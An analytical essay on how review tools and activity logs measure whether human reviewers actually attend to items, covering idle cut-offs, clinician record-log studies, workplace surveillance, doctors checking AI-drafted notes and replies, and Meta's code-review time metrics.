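iMerit warns that if a reviewer switches tabs after Ango Hub's timer has gone idle, the timer can start counting active time again even though the task is hidden. It can run for up to one full cut-off period, which is five minutes by default.

When a connection drops, the server may end the session while the reviewer is still working. How much time the record loses depends on what each heartbeat contains. Parse.ly's heartbeats give the engaged time since the previous one, so if one is lost, its time is missing from the record unless the page sends it again. Chartbeat's give the total for the visit so far, so the next one to arrive fills the gap, provided the server replaces the old total instead of adding to it. If a page sends three heartbeats 15 seconds apart and the second is lost, Parse.ly's method records 30 seconds and Chartbeat's records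 45.

Page visibility is a weak sign of presence when a reviewer has a second monitor. W3C's *Page Visibility Level 2* (2022), a retired draft whose subject is now covered by the HTML standard, defines a page as visible if any part of it shows on at least one screen. An item can stay visible on one monitor while the reviewer answers email on the other. Dataloop's *Performance* describes a labelling tool that keeps a tab active in this situation. Chartbeat instead requires the browser to be the application in use, which excludes time spent on the email but also time spent checking the item against a document in another program.

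The hardest error to repair is counting reviewers as idle while they are reading. iMerit acknowledges that people who read, watch or listen without touching the page can reach the idle cut-off. Chartbeat's rule would count only five of the 76 seconds an average reader spends on a 300-word screen if they scroll once and otherwise keep still. A long pause may be the most careful part of a review, and a longer cut-off would capture more of it, but would also count more time after a reviewer has stopped working.

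Video also makes it hard to detect when someone is idle. V7 and Parse.ly count the time while a video is playing, but Chartbeat excludes it because a video can play in an open tab with nobody watching.

### Asking whether the reviewer is still there

The tool sends a heartbeat signal automatically, and the reviewer may not know about it. A prompt, such as a box with the question "Are you still reviewing this item?", requires an answer. Older Ango Hub documentation mentioned an idleness notice, but iMerit now says the idle setting does not display a separate dialog.

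When the mouse has been still for five minutes, a reply to a prompt shows that someone was at the screen, which a heartbeat cannot show. The software can then count the pause as possible reading. If no reply comes, it can backdate the end of the active period to the last input. The prompt is therefore most useful when the cut-off expires. A prompt every few minutes regardless of activity would interrupt the people who are reading most closely, and they would soon learn to dismiss it without thinking.

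Clicking "yes" on an idle prompt shows only that the reviewer was present at that moment. A reviewer on the phone can click it and go on talking. To check whether the reviewer has taken in the item, the tool would have to ask about the item's contents, which would take time away from the review.

Reviewers can also fake input by using software or a simple device to move the mouse pointer, or by jiggling the mouse while reading something else. Chartbeat admits that it cannot identify all automated traffic, even though it has a commercial reason to separate people from robots. Reviewers have more reason to fake input if active time determines their pay or if managers discipline them for low totals. Tools could look for unnaturally regular movements, but they would have to collect more detailed data about all reviewers, including honest ones.

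### What monitoring costs reviewers

On 19 December 2024, the French data-protection regulator, CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive surveillance, which included recording employees' inactivity. The company's software logged employees as inactive when they had not used the keyboard or mouse for a set time of between 3 and 15 minutes (Lewis Silkin, 2025). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the company could deduct pay for these periods unless employees justified them or made up the time. The fine also covered cameras that continuously recorded picture and sound, so it doesn't show that CNIL would punish the use of an idle timer on its own. But Ango Hub's default cut-off of five minutes falls within the same range, and an employer could use its output in the same way.

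CNIL's *Employee monitoring* describes a €32 million fine against Amazon's French warehouse business. The regulator found the monitoring excessive partly because it tracked how long employees' scanners had been inactive.

Some companies track much more than time. The Daily Beast reported that Elon Musk's company xAI told employees to install Hubstaff, a program that tracks keystrokes and mouse movement and takes screenshots. The company's reasons included gaining "clearer insights into daily tutoring activities", where "tutoring" means work on training its models. One employee called the software "surveillance disguised as productivity". xAI said it would monitor only web addresses and applications during working hours.

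Such programs can also send data beyond the employer. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes how researchers at three American universities tested nine monitoring platforms, including Hubstaff. All nine sent identifying data about workers, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies. A third of the platforms could track a worker's precise location while the app ran in the background or the worker was off duty. A heartbeat inside a review tool doesn't need to share identifying data with outside companies or track location, and an organisation can keep the data on its own server.

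Even a simple timer may change how people work. Bussewitz interviewed a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient. A reviewer who expects the same question has a reason to hurry, which would defeat the purpose of timing reviews to show that they were careful.

Whether closer monitoring is worth these drawbacks depends on what the organisation wants to find out. Elapsed time already shows which reviews were too short, so a heartbeat mainly helps with long ones, by separating some absences from work, which is useful for planning staffing. That benefit seems large enough to justify counting active seconds per item, if reviewers know about it and their pay doesn't depend on it. Screenshots and keystroke logs would probably add nothing that an audit of the decisions wouldn't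 show better.

If the organisation keeps every beat, an analyst can later recalculate the totals with a different cut-off, but the file is also a minute-by-minute record of when each person left their desk. The organisation could instead calculate the totals under two or three cut-offs and then delete the beats, which would preserve most of the analytical value without keeping that record.

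## Clinicians' record logs: how the idle cut-off changes the result

Hospitals and medical researchers have used computer logs to measure working time for years, often to find out how much of a doctor's day goes on paperwork. They have the same problem with idle time as the makers of labelling tools, and their published work shows how much the choice of cut-off can change the total.

The logs come from electronic health records, the software in which clinicians read and write patients' notes, order tests and answer messages. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022) reviewed the research based on these logs in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*. They explain that every certified system must keep an audit log of who viewed, edited or printed any part of a patient's record. Each row in the access log of Epic, a large American vendor, holds an action, the time, the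 patient and the user, according to *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*.

Hospitals keep these logs to find out who looked at a file, which doesn't require recording durations. If a doctor opens a note at 9:02:10 and a lab result at 9:05:10, the log shows when each was opened but not what the doctor did in between. The doctor may have read the note for the full three minutes or left the room a second after opening it.

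Researchers therefore calculate time from the gaps between logged actions. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents*, applied a simple version of this method to 15.9 million actions by 101 doctors in training at Stanford. They credited each gap to the action before it, so the three minutes above would count as reading the note. If a gap was longer than five minutes, they assumed the doctor was idle and counted none of it. By this measure, the doctors averaged 5.38 hours a day in the record. The method counts no time for the last action before a break, because it discards the whole gap that follows.

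### The rules in use

Epic and its competitor Cerner calculate active time automatically and give the results to their customers. Epic stops counting after five seconds without input. Cerner counts the time between actions that are less than 45 seconds apart. It also counts a minute as active if the user makes more than 15 keystrokes, more than three mouse clicks or more than 1,700 pixels of mouse movement, which is less than the width of a standard monitor. The review by Rule and colleagues originally gave only Cerner's per-minute rule. *Correction to: Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (2022) added the 45-second rule.

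Researchers who process the raw logs themselves have used cut-offs of 30, 45, 60 or 90 seconds, or five minutes. Others divide the day into blocks of one or five minutes and count every block that contains any activity.

The effect of an idle cut-off depends on what the software counts as input. Epic's timer responds to any mouse activity or keystroke, according to *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024). The study used this timer for 200,081 American physicians and found an average of 5.8 active hours for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, including work done outside clinic hours. That is a large total for a five-second cut-off. A person working at a screen probably moves the mouse every few seconds, but opens a new part of the record much less often. Five seconds would therefore be far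 too short for an audit log, which records only the opening of new parts of the record. Wang and colleagues found an average of similar size with a five-minute cut-off, but they studied different doctors, used a different signal and counted per day worked, so the similarity doesn't show that the two cut-offs give equivalent results.

### One log under five cut-offs

Suppose a reviewer opens an item at 0 seconds and the log records inputs at 4, 30, 70, 170, 180, 1,980 and 1,990 seconds. The last input is the decision, so the elapsed time is 1,990 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The gaps before the seven inputs last 4, 26, 40, 100, 10, 1,800 and 10 seconds.

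An analyst can either drop or cap a gap longer than the cut-off. *Dropping* counts none of the gap as attended time, as a timer does with backdating and as Wang and colleagues did. *Capping* counts only the time up to the cut-off, as a timer does without backdating. The table gives the attended time in seconds under each rule.

| Idle cut-off | Longer gaps dropped | Longer gaps capped |
|---|---|---|
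| 5 seconds | 4 | 34 |
| 30 seconds | 50 | 140 |
| 45 seconds | 90 | 180 |
| 90 seconds | 90 | 270 |
| 300 seconds | 190 | 490 |

The same eight inputs can give a review time of anything from four seconds to more than eight minutes. If a proper check takes at least two minutes, the reviewer fails at every cut-off up to 90 seconds when the analyst drops long gaps, but passes with a 30-second cut-off when the analyst caps them. The block method gives 300 seconds with one-minute blocks, five of which contain an input, and 600 seconds with five-minute blocks, two of which do.

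For each gap longer than the cut-off, the capped total exceeds the dropped total by the length of the cut-off. With a 30-second cut-off, there are three such gaps, so the totals differ by 90 seconds. With a 300-second cut-off, only the half-hour gap is long enough, and the totals differ by 300 seconds.

A report that gives only the cut-off is incomplete, because it doesn't say how longer gaps are counted. Published descriptions of Epic's method have this problem. Rule and colleagues describe active use as periods in which the gaps are shorter than five seconds, which sounds as if longer gaps are dropped. Holmgren and colleagues describe a five-second inactivity timeout, which could mean that the clock runs for five seconds after each input and then stops. In the example, the first reading gives four seconds and the second gives 34.

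The dropped total is the same at cut-offs of 45 and 90 seconds because no gap in this log falls between those lengths. The total falls to 24 seconds at a cut-off of 22.5 seconds and rises to 190 seconds at a cut-off of 180, so an analyst who tried only 45 and 90 would wrongly conclude that the choice hardly matters.

Wang and colleagues tested their cut-off by recalculating the average day at every whole number of minutes from five to ten. They judged the results robust because the standard deviation of the averages was 28.8 minutes. That judgment seems generous, because six numbers with that standard deviation must span at least 52 minutes. Moving the cut-off from five to ten minutes therefore apparently added close to an hour, or more, to a day of about five and a half hours. They also didn't try any cut-off shorter than five minutes, although most of those other researchers use are shorter.

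Their other argument for five minutes is that 98.4% of all gaps fell below it, but those gaps may account for a much smaller share of the time. In the example, six of the seven gaps are shorter than five minutes, but together they make up less than a tenth of the elapsed time. The few long gaps also matter if the analyst caps them instead of dropping them. First-year trainees in general medicine logged a median of 1,669 actions a day, so if 1.6% of their gaps exceeded five minutes, each trainee had about 27 such gaps on a typical day. Crediting five minutes for each gap would add roughly two and a quarter hours to an average day of 5.6 hours.

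### A long read and a short absence

The reviewer was probably away during the half-hour gap in the example, since few people look at one screen for 30 minutes without touching anything. The gaps of 40 and 100 seconds are harder to interpret. If the reviewer was away for the half hour, talked to a colleague for the 40 seconds, and read a hospital discharge summary for the 100 seconds, the true attended time is 1,990 − 1,800 − 40 = 150 seconds.

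If gaps longer than the cut-off are dropped, no cut-off gives the correct total of 150 seconds. Any cut-off long enough to count the 100 seconds of reading also counts the 40 seconds of conversation, so as the cut-off rises, the total jumps from 90 seconds to 190.

Capping each gap at about 33 seconds gives the correct total of 150 seconds, but only by coincidence. The rule credits the reviewer with 33 seconds each for the reading, the conversation and the half hour away. The time credited for the two absences roughly offsets the 67 seconds of reading that the rule leaves out, but these errors may not cancel on other items.

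An idle cut-off misclassifies some time whenever a person's longest spell of quiet reading outlasts their shortest absence, which must happen all the time in ordinary work. Absences and distractions are often much shorter than the 76 seconds an average reader spends on a 300-word page. In a 2014 laboratory study by Calderwood and colleagues, 58 students studied for three hours and were distracted an average of 35 times, for 25 minutes in total, or about 43 seconds per distraction. A distraction of that length would count as work under Cerner's rule, while an undisturbed read of one page might not.

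More information about the pattern of inputs can help. Researchers who build tutoring software have had observers record when pupils are off task, then looked for signs of it in the logs. Baker found in 2007 that 80 seconds was the best single cut-off for detecting off-task behaviour. His most accurate model also used other features, such as a very slow action straight after a very fast one. Tutoring exercises consist of short steps, so 80 seconds would probably be a poor cut-off for people who review contracts or medical histories.

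### How often researchers state and test their rule

Rule and colleagues found 102 studies, published between July 2019 and December 2021, that used measures derived from these logs. Of the 58 that reported how long people actively used the record, 34 described how they defined active use or cited an article that did. For the other 24, a reader can't tell whether an hour of active use was nearly continuous clicking or included several four-minute pauses.

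Even the studies that gave their rule were often impossible to compare. Seventeen of those that processed raw logs reported a total or partial time in the record, divided by days, patients, shifts or something else. Only three pairs used the same rule for active time and the same divisor. Studies based on the vendors' figures were far more uniform, because everyone who uses Epic's measure gets the same five-second idle cut-off. Those figures may still be inaccurate, and the shared cut-off doesn't help anyone compare a hospital that uses Epic with one that uses Cerner.

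Seventeen of the 102 studies warned that their measures might undercount, for instance because a clinician may read a chart for some time without clicking or typing. Six warned of overcounting, often because they couldn't separate work in different settings. Twenty-two pointed out that the logs don't capture work done outside the record.

Only eight studies reported checking their measures against another source, and most of the checks had little to do with idle time. Three compared working hours inferred from the logs with hours that trainees reported or GPS recorded. Two checked which clinicians had treated which patients. Two compared time in the record with the clinicians' own estimates, a doubtful standard because people are not very good at remembering how long they spent on something. One compared the log with screen recordings.

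Cerner has apparently done a much larger test, comparing its measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians in five health systems. One of the 102 studies mentions the test, but Rule and colleagues reported in 2022 that the results had not been published, and none of the later studies described below includes them.

### Checks against observation and screen recordings

*Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared logged times with times observed on screen recordings. The two had a correlation of 0.98, and each logged minute corresponded to 0.95 minutes of observed use, which is close agreement for the total time spent in the record.

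Smaller units of work are harder to time. *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases*, a report from a mental health hospital in Toronto, tested Cerner's figures in a copy of the record system with invented patients. A research assistant worked through ten scripted tasks over three days, with deliberate pauses, while a spreadsheet and a screen recorder captured the true times. Cerner's times differed from these by 9% to 60%. The differences were below 20% for total time in the record and for time spent on orders, but on one of the three days they reached 57–60% for writing documents and reviewing charts.

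The idle rule probably caused only part of this. Cerner's software has to assign each action to an activity, and it sometimes counted document work under a different part of the chart. The study also had only one tester, so it can't show how the error varies between people who click constantly and people who sit and read, the difference that matters most for an idle cut-off.

The Toronto report also describes earlier research in eye clinics, where observers timed clinicians in person. Between 65% and 69% of the log-based estimates were within three minutes of the observed time, but 17% to 24% were more than five minutes off. Errors of that size may average out over a month, but they would make the figure for a single short review useless.

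Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, got much closer. Observers followed nine primary-care doctors through 101 appointments, and the times derived from the log differed from theirs by less than 0.8 minutes. However, the researchers had used the same appointments to build their method. The log could not show when a doctor entered or left the examination room, so they filled these "black holes" with random values drawn from the durations the observers had recorded. They then examined the largest discrepancies and adjusted the algorithm. The close agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be on new appointments. The study was also about the timeline of an appointment, so it provides little evidence about whether a doctor who had stopped clicking was reading.

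The most direct work on that question so far is Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues' *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision* (2025). They argue that there is not enough data to measure inactivity between audit log entries, and propose measuring it from video of the screen. Their program compares successive frames and treats the user as active when something changes. They checked it against clinicians' own annotations of 86 minutes of real recordings, and it identified the task correctly for 94% of the time. Its estimates of active time were good when clinicians looked through test results, where the screen changes visibly, but worse when they wrote notes. Shortening the initial inactivity threshold improved the estimates, and they recommend setting a separate threshold for each task.

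Researchers have published later checks, but these are small and none tests Epic's five-second rule. Screen recordings are also limited as ground truth, because a page that stays still for 100 seconds looks the same whether the doctor is reading it or has gone to see a patient. An observer in the room or a camera pointed at the clinician could at least establish whether the clinician was there.

The Toronto report suggests dealing with inaccurate totals by looking at the percentage change from before to after an intervention and ignoring the absolute number of minutes. This works if the error stays the same, but a new tool may well change it. When a doctor types a note for two minutes, the input is steady and a five-second rule counts nearly all of that time. If software drafts the note and the doctor spends the same two minutes reading it, scrolling every 20 seconds, the rule counts almost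 nothing. The log would then show the doctor spending much less time on the note, although the actual time had not changed.

### When the handling of gaps changes a study's findings

A cut-off that made every total 20% too low would do little harm if the totals were used only to compare people or to find out what correlates with good results. Kovanović, Gašević and colleagues (2015), in *Does Time-on-task Estimation Matter?*, tested whether the error is that uniform. They used logs from Moodle, a widely used platform for online courses. Moodle records when a student opens a page or submits something, but not how long anything takes.

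Their main data came from 81 students who had completed an online master's course in software engineering. From about 167,000 log entries, they estimated in 15 ways how long each student had spent on five activities, such as viewing assignments, reading course materials and writing forum messages. The simplest way was to count every gap between entries in full, even if it lasted all night. Other methods capped gaps at 10, 30 or 60 minutes, or replaced each longer gap with the student's own average for that activity. The methods also differed in how they treated the last action before a new login, since the student had certainly left at some point in between. The researchers then calculated how well the five times from each method predicted the students' grades.

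The times accounted for 6% of the variation in final grades when the gaps were left unadjusted, and 28% when every gap over ten minutes was replaced by the student's average. The lower figure is no better than noise, because five random numbers for each of 81 students would account for about 6% on average. Two researchers using the same log could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether time online was related to grades.

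They could also have disagreed about which activities mattered. With unadjusted gaps, time spent on course materials had almost no relationship with the final grade. Under the ten-minute replacement rule, the relationship was strongly negative, and students who spent longer on the materials did worse than students who were similar in the other activities. A researcher might build a theory about struggling students on that result, even though it depends on how the analyst treated long gaps.

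No method was best for every outcome. The one that predicted final grades best came second to last for an assignment on the course readings. The best method for that assignment left long gaps alone and discarded only the last action before each new login. Some findings held up under all 15 methods. For example, students who spent more time writing forum messages got higher marks for participation, perhaps because the activity and the mark were so closely related. The researchers repeated the exercise with about 4,000 students in nine courses that combined classroom teaching with Moodle, and concluded that the method matters most in fully online courses, where students use the platform more.

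The study shows that the choice of method can change a conclusion, but it doesn't show which method gives the right number of minutes, because nobody watched the students and a measure can predict grades well without measuring time accurately. Choosing the method that gives the strongest result would also make it easy to find patterns that aren't there. *Fine-Grained Versus Coarse-Grained Data for Estimating Time-on-Task in Learning Programming*, a later study that logged students' individual keystrokes, suggests that differences in the time measure may partly explain why published results contradict each other.

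The cut-off can also reverse comparisons between reviewers. Suppose one reviewer reads an item in three 40-second stretches, scrolling between them, and another clicks through it every ten seconds for a minute. If the analyst drops gaps longer than 30 seconds, the first reviewer gets no credit and the second gets 60 seconds. With a 45-second cut-off, the first gets 120 seconds and the second still gets 60. A manager who used the shorter cut-off would wrongly conclude that the second reviewer spent more time reading.

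One remedy is to set a separate idle cut-off for each kind of task. Rotelli and Monreale (2022), in *Time-on-Task Estimation by data-driven Outlier Detection based on Learning Activities*, work out what counts as an unusually long gap for each learning activity, and report more accurate estimates than earlier methods gave. A review tool could similarly allow longer pauses on a page of dense text than on a two-line reply. But it should not credit reviewers with the time the text ought to take to read. Kovanović and colleagues describe a study that estimated reading time by multiplying the number of messages by their average length and an average reading speed, and point out that this can't detect skimming. An auditor who did this would assume that the reviewer had read the item, which is what the audit was supposed to find out.

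## Clinicians checking text drafted by AI

Since 2023, hospitals have been adding tools to their record systems to draft replies to patients' messages or write up consultations. A clinician is supposed to check each draft before sending or signing it. Several research teams have timed clinicians doing this, and a few have tested whether clinicians notice mistakes in the drafts, but very few have done both.

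### Replies to patients

The University of California San Diego's health system was one of the first to try AI-drafted replies, in the summer of 2023. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) covers 10,679 replies by 122 primary-care doctors. Of the 52 who volunteered, 25 chosen at random got the drafts immediately and the rest got them three weeks later. The other 70 doctors, who had not volunteered, served as a comparison group. Language models have improved greatly since then, but later studies have measured time in much the same way.

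The researchers used Epic's access log to measure *read time* and *reply time*. Read time ran from when the doctor last selected the message to when they clicked "reply", "start with draft" or "start blank reply". Reply time ran from that click until the doctor sent the reply. The paper mentions no idle cut-off, so both measures appear to include idle time. If a doctor read the message, looked something up in the patient's record and then selected the message again, read time would leave out the first reading.

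When drafts were available, read time rose by an estimated 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and replies got 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance. The rise in read time is small in absolute terms. The median went from 26 to 31 seconds in the first group and from 21 to 23 seconds in the comparison group. In the delayed group, it had already risen from 25 to 29 seconds before the doctors had any drafts, and it reached 32 seconds once they did.

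Tai-Seale and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra read time. Doctors now had to read both the patient's message and the draft, and they may also have been looking for invented content. The first explanation is enough by itself, since an average reader gets through about 20 words in five seconds, and two drafts that the paper prints in full run to 103 and 160 words. Read time also stops when the doctor clicks "start with draft", so any checking after that is counted, along with typing, as reply time.

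Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, for 16 weeks in 2024. They analysed 919 replies, separating those that used an AI draft from those that didn't. They excluded messages with more than ten minutes of reading time (4%) or more than six minutes of drafting time (also 4%), reasoning that the clinician had probably been interrupted or was doing something else. Because this rule drops the whole message, it would also exclude an unusually careful check of a long record.

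The table gives the median times in seconds. The medians in a row don't add up to the median total.

| How the clinician replied | Reading | Drafting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started with the draft, kept under 10% of it | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Started with the draft, kept 10% or more | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Clinicians who used the draft spent 14 seconds less on drafting than those who started from scratch, but 19 seconds more on reading, and the totals were not significantly different. Timing only the drafting would have shown a saving of about 16%. The drafts in the last row had a median of 53 words, which takes an average reader 13 seconds, so the extra reading time was roughly enough to read the draft once, with little left to look anything up. The comparison is loose because clinicians chose when to use a draft, and replies written from scratch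 were also shorter, at 34 words against 54, and some of those messages may have needed only a one-line answer.

Time per reply also leaves out time spent looking at drafts that never led to a reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of audit logs from 75 staff at a New York health system, found that drafts shortened turnaround by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds a message according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, or four for each one they did answer. If staff looked at each of those four drafts for five seconds, that would offset the 20 seconds saved on the reply.

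### A timer that leaves out the last read-through

Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, tested a tool that suggested how to continue a sentence as junior doctors typed the conclusions of discharge letters at the eye hospital in Freiburg, Germany. The doctors could accept a suggestion with a keystroke or keep typing. The trial covered 27 junior doctors and 15,615 letters over a year. It was not randomised. Eleven doctors chose to keep using the tool, and 13 of the 16 in the control group had tried it and given up.

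The timer started when a doctor clicked into the text editor. It stopped when they did anything other than edit text, such as clicking on another part of the record or opening another program. The researchers then backdated the end of each session to the last keystroke.

Counting time only up to the last keystroke excludes idle time after the typing is done, but it also excludes any final check that doesn't lead to a change. Suppose a doctor types a 60-word conclusion in 80 seconds, reads it through silently for 30 seconds and then clicks elsewhere. The timer records 80 seconds, as it would if the doctor had skipped the read-through. If the doctor spots a wrong dose at the end of the 30 seconds and corrects it, the correction becomes the new last keystroke and the whole read-through counts. Time spent comparing the letter with the examination findings elsewhere in the patient's record is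 also excluded, because clicking on them stops the timer.

By contrast, a pause in the middle of a letter counts in full if the doctor stays in the editor and then resumes typing, even if the pause is a ten-minute phone call. Epic's five-second rule would exclude nearly all of that call. The workstation locks and ends the session only after 15 minutes without input.

Heilmeyer and colleagues divided the number of words by the editing time. Doctors who used the tool went from 39.5 to 46.7 words a minute, and the others went from 41.8 to 44.4. The difference in improvement was statistically significant. Some increase was almost inevitable, since accepting a suggestion adds a string of words with very little typing. The researchers warn that the result is not direct evidence that doctors spent less time on each letter, because a doctor who writes faster may also write more.

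The trial measured "review burden" by counting rounds of review. A senior doctor had to approve every letter and could send it back, so the minimum was one round. The average fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among doctors who used the tool and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others, and the difference between those changes was not significant. The researchers did not time the senior doctors, and one who approved every letter unread would produce a count of 1, the best possible score. The researchers acknowledge that the count does not directly assess whether the letters were correct.

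### Wrong drafts that doctors sent

None of these studies planted mistakes in the drafts, so they can't show how much the checking caught. Biro and colleagues planted errors in a 2025 simulation. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary-care doctors each reviewed and edited 18 AI-generated replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelt a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

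PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports how 20 doctors handled four faulty replies drafted by AI. The average doctor missed 66.6% of the errors, and at least 65% of the doctors missed any given error. Depending on the draft, 35–45% sent the faulty reply unchanged. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance.

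At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and at most nine sent any given faulty draft unedited. So at least four doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in, perhaps changing only the tone or adding a greeting. An auditor who treated any edit as proof of a check would have wrongly concluded that these doctors had checked the draft for errors.

Neither account gives review times, so we can't tell whether the doctors who missed errors were the ones who reviewed quickly. The experiment was also small. The doctors might have been less careful than usual because a simulated inbox carries no risk to a real patient. But they might have been more careful, because they knew they were in a study and many doctors deal with their real inboxes at the end of a long day.

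### Eleven minutes a summary, and half the omissions missed

At least one recent study measured both review time and missed errors. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, developed software that flags likely mistakes in AI-written medical summaries. To test it, three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, a mix of consultation transcripts and hospital records. They read the source and the AI's summary, highlighted important source sentences that the summary had left out, and edited the summary. The software's flags were shown or hidden at random for each document.

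Without flags, a review took 11.4 minutes on average, and the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, a review took 11.3 minutes, and they found 60.3%, though this improvement might be due to chance.

The three clinicians without flags spent 8.4 seconds per source sentence, enough time for an average reader to read about 33 words. Some of that time went on highlighting and editing, but it would comfortably pass most minimum-reading-time tests. They still missed half of the omissions they were looking for. Individually, they found 70%, 63% and 20%. The paper reports only their combined average time, so it does not show whether the clinician who found 20% worked faster.

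The study has serious limits. The clinicians were co-authors, and another language model, GPT-5, decided which omissions were real. Clinicians who checked a sample of GPT-5's labels mostly agreed with them but disagreed with each other about what a consultation summary should include. Some of the omissions counted as missed were probably sentences that a reasonable doctor would leave out.

In their main result, Bedi and colleagues report that coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with no increase in review time. But they count an omission as covered if the clinician highlighted it or the software flagged it, so a flag that the clinician ignored still counts. Clinicians highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences. When GPT-5 compared 70 of the summaries before and after editing, the omission rate had dropped by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen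 flags.

Omissions matter because they are so common in AI-written notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. They also found the opposite error in two of the three commercial tools they tested, which recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where no examination could have taken place. A doctor who remembers that the consultation was by phone can catch that error by reading the note. However long reviewers spend on the note, they can notice a missing allergy only if they remember it or go back to the conversation. The minimum time for a proper check may therefore need to include time spent on the source as well as the draft.

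Fox and colleagues report that in an experiment where Biro's team planted errors, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The language models that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than chance at finding omissions, so omissions may be less of a special problem for people than for those models.

### Why "time saved" is ambiguous

When a doctor starts from a draft, there is less to type but something new to check. If reading the patient's message takes as long as before,

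time saved = typing avoided − checking added

Suppose doctors used to take 90 seconds to type a certain kind of reply. One doctor now spends 40 seconds checking the AI's draft against the patient's record and 20 seconds editing it, which saves 30 seconds. Another spends 5 seconds glancing at the draft and 10 seconds editing it, which saves 75 seconds. The second doctor looks more efficient, but 35 of the 45 extra seconds saved came from checking less. If a log records only the total time, researchers can't tell how much of the saving came from less checking.

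The same doubt applies to much larger studies. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health centres, of whom 1,809 adopted AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled care. Much of that time was surely typing they no longer had to do, but it is unknown how much was checking they didn't do. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that the published evidence shows neither that clinicians really review these notes nor that they are good at it. They also argue that writing a note forces a doctor to think through the case, whereas a fluent draft encourages the doctor to accept it quickly. If so, some of the typing that adopters avoided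 had also served as checking.

The amount of editing doesn't show how carefully clinicians read a draft, because they would change little in a good one whether they checked all of it or approved it unread. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a pilot with three doctors and 24 cases, the doctors changed only about 8% of the AI's text but did not feel that they had saved time. The paper attributes this to their responsibility for the report, which meant they had to verify all of it.

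Some estimates of the time saved by AI drafting assume that clinicians checked the drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers 248 notes that an AI scribe drafted for 20 doctors. It calculates that typing the final text by hand at 52 words a minute would have taken 17.4 hours, and that reviewing the AI's 44,589 words would take 3.1 hours. The review time, 45 seconds a note, is based on an average reading speed, not on timing the doctors. The median number of words they deleted was zero, which could mean that the drafts contained very few mistakes or that the doctors found very few.

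For comparison, *For the record*, a review of research on voice tools for clinical notes, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. That is six times as long, although it includes making the changes. The review also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A hospital would also record a time saving if its doctors stopped checking drafts.

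## Code review at Meta: waiting time and looking time

The hospital studies mostly couldn't separate the time clinicians saved by typing less from the time they saved by checking less. Meta faced a similar problem when it set out to speed up code review, so it measured waiting time and looking time separately.

In code review, a programmer proposes a change to a program and at least one colleague examines it before it goes into use. Most programmers call the proposal a pull request, but Meta calls it a diff. The review tool shows which lines the author added or removed. Reviewers can comment, ask for a new version or accept the change, which the author then merges into the shared code. If the author is an AI agent, the reviewer checks its output in the same tool.

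### Time In Review and Eyeball Time

Meta reported in a 2022 engineering blog post that the median diff in early 2021 spent only a few hours in review, but the slowest quarter could take as much as a day. Engineers whose slowest quarter of diffs took longer were less satisfied with code review. Meta therefore set out to reduce *Time In Review*, the total time a diff spends waiting for a reviewer to act, excluding the time the author spends on revisions.

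Reviewers could reduce Time In Review by approving diffs without reading them, so Meta added a guardrail, a second measure that should not get worse as Time In Review improves. Meta chose *Eyeball Time*, the total time reviewers spend looking at a diff, reasoning that more rubber-stamping would lower it.

Suppose an author publishes a diff at 9:00. A reviewer opens it at 13:00, reads for six minutes and asks for a correction. The author sends a new version at 15:06. The reviewer opens it at 16:06, reads for four minutes and accepts it. The author merges it immediately.

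| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Publication to merge | 7 hours 10 minutes |
| Time In Review | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| Eyeball Time | 10 minutes |

Looking takes up about 3% of Time In Review in this example, and nearly all the rest is waiting time. If the reviewer had read half as carefully and finished in five minutes, Time In Review would have fallen by less than 2%. Time In Review is therefore almost useless for detecting skimming, and a large drop in it nearly always means shorter waits.

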